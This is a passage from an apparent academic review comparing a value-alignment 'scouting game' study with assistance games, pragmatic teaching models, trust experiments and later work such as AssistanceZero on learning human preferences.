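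The researchers also did not report whether better alignment led to better play. The game calculates an overall score from the true weights, so the comparison would have been straightforward. It matters because scouts may misorder two minor goals and still choose the best route, or rank every goal correctly and choose a poor route because the sizes of their weights are off. Yuan and colleagues leave the effect of alignment on task performance to future work.

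## Comparison with assistance games and later experiments

The scouting game closely resembles an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed such games as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. Their game has these parts:

- a set of world states;
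- one set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function that depends on the state, the actions and θ;
- a starting distribution over states and parameters, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

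The human sees θ at the start and the robot doesn't. Both see the current state and each other's actions, and they receive the same reward R at every step. The best pair of strategies maximizes the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ….

The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though no rule requires either, because both get more reward when the robot knows the reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the human's items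 but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

The best way to do a task is not always the best way to teach it. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 random reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that robots learned more from demonstrations planned as teaching than from those that simply earned the most reward.

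### How the scouting game fits

| Assistance game | Scouting game |
|---|---|
| World state | The map and the scouts' positions |
| Human's actions | Eight combinations of accept and reject |
| Robot's actions | Proposals and moves |
| Reward parameters | The four weights of the true value |
| Shared reward | The overall score |

The fit isn't exact, because both players in the formal game see the whole state, while parts of the scouts' map stay hidden from everyone. The user also has less freedom than the human in the examples above. A user who wants to show that gold matters can't walk towards it and has to wait for a suitable proposal.

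A bigger difference is that Yuan and colleagues give the scouts fixed rules instead of solving for the best pair of strategies. The scouts plan with a single estimate of the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting on the mean of its beliefs is optimal for a robot that has nothing more to learn. That would justify the scouts' planning at the very end of the game, but before then their uncertainty matters. A robot that plays an assistance game well may choose an action because the human's response will be informative, or wait for the human when a mistake would be serious. The scouts do neither, and after a rejection they carry out their new plan however unsure they are.

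The shortcut is understandable because the optimal solution assumes the human and the robot can agree on their strategies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves call this infeasible in reality, and the scouts had to work with students they had never met.

The 2016 and 2022 articles open with the same warning from Wiener. The 2022 article cites the book *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 article, but it doesn't cite the 2016 article or the work closest to its own learning rule.

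### The closest precursor

That work is by Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. They solve an assistance game with a human who makes mistakes but teaches on purpose. The human chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best result the team can expect after that action, given what the robot currently believes. As with the constants in the scouts' rule, a higher β means fewer mistakes. The robot then updates its belief about each possible goal by Bayes' rule:

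new belief in θ is proportional to (probability that a human with goal θ would act this way) × (old belief in θ)

This is circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the value the human assigns to it. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game to find values and interpretations that are consistent at every step.

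Their demonstration is a simulated kitchen with three ingredients. In one game, the human wants soup, but the robot believes the goal is salad. The human waits one turn instead of adding spinach. A robot that interprets the human's actions literally learns too little from this, but a pragmatic one reasons that a human who wanted salad would have added the spinach. The scouts draw the same kind of inference from the combinations of answers that a user didn't choose.

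With four recipes and β = 5, the teaching human and the pragmatic robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time. The success rate was 46% when the human ignored what the robot might infer and the robot took each action literally. With a much more error-prone human (β = 1), the rates were 29% and 24%. The human was simulated and behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed, so these gains were measured under ideal conditions.

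The scouts' level-2 update is a version of this idea that needs less computation. It stops after one step of reasoning about the teacher, whereas Fisac and colleagues find a solution in which each side's expectations of the other are correct. The robot in the kitchen also keeps a probability for every recipe and considers how its actions will affect what it learns later.

The two models also give the teacher different aims. The human in the kitchen wants a good meal and teaches only as much as helps to make one. The scouts' imagined user wants the scouts' weights to be accurate, even when an error would not change the route. A real user who accepts three paths because all are good enough may therefore teach the scouts something unintended.

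The scouts' version has practical advantages, though. It works with continuous weights on a map of 400 tiles, and it starts from literal meanings for "accept" and "reject". The solutions Fisac and colleagues look for may not be unique. For example, if a human can press a blue or a red button, blue could just as consistently mean "fetch the red object", as long as both sides expect it.

### Showing the teacher what the robot believes

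To choose a helpful action, the human in the kitchen has to know the robot's current belief. Fisac and colleagues assume that people can infer this from the robot's behaviour and treat their errors as noise. In the scouting study, the scouts tell users what they believe, and the researchers measure whether users understand it. Users who saw only proposals didn't get better at understanding the scouts' beliefs during the game, which suggests that the assumption can fail.

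Other researchers had already argued that robots should help people to understand them. *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) models how people infer a robot's objective from its behaviour, then selects the examples that should teach them the most. For example, an autonomous car shows how it trades safety against speed when it changes lanes with another car in the way, but reveals little about its driving style on an empty road. The scouts instead propose the plan they rate highest and rely on text to explain the rest, so a user may see several rounds of proposals that reveal little about the scouts' objective.

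Huang also studied feedback to human teachers. People taught a robot to sort objects, and the robot used its gaze to show what it expected the teacher to do next. Teachers who got feedback had a more accurate idea of how well the robot had learned to sort. In simulations, teachers without feedback significantly overestimated the robot.

Nine months before the scouting article appeared, Sanneman and Shah argued in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people teach a robot more efficiently if they can see the gaps in its understanding of the reward function. They proposed an experiment but reported no data. The scouting study later tested a version of this idea in an interactive experiment and measured both the human and robot sides.

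### When people don't teach as the robot expects

The most serious objection to the level-2 update comes from an earlier paper, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), which examines what happens if a robot assumes that a person is teaching when the person is just doing the task. In the paper's example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. A person who is teaching would cross the grass to show that it's allowed, so a pragmatic robot that sees someone stay on the pavement concludes that grass is probably forbidden. But the person may have just taken one of two equally good routes.

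They prove that this mistake is worse than the opposite one. Write U(human, robot) for the payoff that the two share. A literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal human, and a pragmatic robot responds as well as possible to a teaching human. The teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does. It follows that

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

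A pragmatic robot can therefore achieve both the best and the worst result in the list. It is still the best choice if designers can be sure that people will teach as the model predicts.

The human data are more worrying. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 people recruited online moved through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and that they would also earn the learner's points. Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot and checked how often each identified the right reward function.

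The literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic robot with both groups. Its advantage with people who were trying to teach was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic robot should have done clearly better with them, as it did when simulated humans followed the model.

One reason is that people varied. The teaching model described only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help. A model can predict most actions well and still be wrong about the few that distinguish one goal from another.

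The proof doesn't apply directly to the scouts, because it assumes a robot that responds optimally to its model of the human, while the scouts take a small gradient step. Their users also judge paths rather than demonstrate them. But the risk is similar. If a user accepts a path just because it looks good, the level-2 term treats that answer as a deliberate lesson and moves the weights further than the answer's literal meaning justifies.

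In the 2021 study by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, however, accounting for teaching did help with human teachers, who could see what the learner currently believed. The people in Milli and Dragan's data had no feedback from a learner. Plausibly, people teach more as the model assumes when they can see what the learner has understood. If so, the scouts' explanations might make the level-2 assumption safer, and the update would be riskiest in the group that saw only proposals.

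As a related remedy, Milli and Dragan suggest helping people become better teachers, perhaps by giving them simpler robots. The scouting study helped people teach but did not test a simpler robot. Given these results, literal scouts with full explanations might well have matched the more complicated system.

### Does learning a person's values raise trust?

Nobody appears to have repeated the scouting experiment directly. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the learning half of the work to a more realistic setting. It uses a language model to let household robots learn preferences from instructions and from adjustments people make in daily life. Zilong Zheng, one of the lead authors of the 2022 paper, also contributed to this one.

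*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to one of the comparisons that the scouting study left out. In its experiment, 54 students took part in a simulated search for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first, and the player then decided. Sending the armoured robot protected the player's health but took extra time. Unlike the scouts' users, these players chose for themselves how much health and time mattered.

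Each player did three missions, each with a different robot. One robot assumed that the player shared its weights. Another learned the player's weights and used them to predict the player's behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The adaptive robot learned the player's weights and adopted them. In the first experiment, learning started from an estimate based on earlier players. In the second, it started with every weight equally likely.

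| | Doesn't learn | Learns but doesn't adapt | Learns and adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate (30 players)** | | | |
| Average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting estimate (24 players)** | | | |
| Average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
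| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The robot's adaptation made a large difference to trust and agreement in the second experiment but none in the first. Team performance didn't differ significantly in either. In the first experiment, players said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that didn't learn, perhaps because its changes made it less predictable.

The scouts' situation is more like the second experiment, since they start with equal weights. Bhat and colleagues' results therefore give some reason to think that adapting to users can raise trust. The scouting study found no difference in trust between its groups, but all its scouts adapted and only their explanations varied. Players in the later study also had more opportunity to notice a bad match, because they saw what they lost from each decision and rated their trust after every site. However,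 their robot had only one weight to learn and gave no explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations and adaptation work better together.

### Matching beliefs and matching values

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the assumption that people know what the robot believes. It adds the human's estimate of the robot's belief to an assistance game, much as the scouting study does, though it doesn't cite that study. Its simulated human keeps 100 guesses at the robot's belief, gives more weight to those that explain the robot's latest action, and uses the weighted guesses to decide how to teach.

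In simulated kitchens and grids, this method brought the robot closer to the human's true preferences than three alternatives did. The human's estimate came to match the robot's belief sooner when the human was more rational, after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. But the robot learned the true preferences better at β = 5 than at β = 10, apparently because the human at β = 10 gave it less useful information.

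A person can therefore know exactly what a robot believes while the robot is still wrong. Similarly, in the scouting experiment, full explanations improved users' estimates but did not detectably help the scouts more than brief ones did. However, Li and colleagues tested no people, and their robot plans as if the human already knew its belief. Users in the scouting experiment had only about 16 rounds, so a method that needs 80 steps or more would also have to become much faster.

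### Explanations on a real robot arm

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested explanations with a physical robot. Twelve people guided its arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug across a table. They had to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. The robot had learned from earlier demonstrations, which neglected one of these goals. Each person tried three ways of being asked for three more demonstrations: with no guidance, after the robot showed the path it would currently take, and after it named the goal it was unsure about.

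The researchers measured how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the paths the robot would choose, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality rose by 0.021 with explanations, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its path. Explanations did significantly better than each alternative (p < 0.001), although they raised quality only slightly.

Much of this effect came from the learning rule. After an explanation, the robot treated the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the goal it had named. When Merker and colleagues removed this weighting, quality fell by 0.017 with explanations too. When they applied it to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The study therefore doesn't confirm the scouting result, which didn't depend on a change in the learning rule, but it suggests that explanations can also help a robot interpret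 what a person does next, because the robot has directed their attention to a particular goal.

The explanations changed what people attended to. After watching only the robot's path, people often misidentified the goal it had neglected, which fits the finding that the scouts' proposals alone taught users little. But even when the robot named a goal, people didn't always respond the same way. When it expressed uncertainty about the laptop, some kept the arm as far away as possible, while others moved it closer to demonstrate a safe working distance. The scouts' full explanations avoid some of this ambiguity because they identify which goal a scout is favouring over which others.

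People didn't find teaching significantly less demanding with explanations. Five preferred explanations, five preferred seeing the path and two preferred no guidance. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Assistance games at a larger scale

In 2022 there was a good practical reason not to solve an assistance game properly, because earlier solutions had handled only around ten possible goals in small worlds. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved one with more than 10^400 possible goals. Their assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. A neural network predicts both the finished house and the player's next actions, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible futures. Unlike the scouts, it therefore takes its uncertainty about the goal into account when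 planning.

With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3%. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone.

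The assistant learned to interpret corrections without a hand-written rule like the scouts' level-2 update. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the other extra blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it with a model of the player that combined planning with imitation of recorded games. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted people's actions poorly. The scouts' designers could similarly fit their model of the user to the answers that people gave.

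However, the Minecraft assistant communicates only through what it builds. A player who wants to know what it has inferred is in much the same position as a user in the scouting game who sees proposals without explanations.
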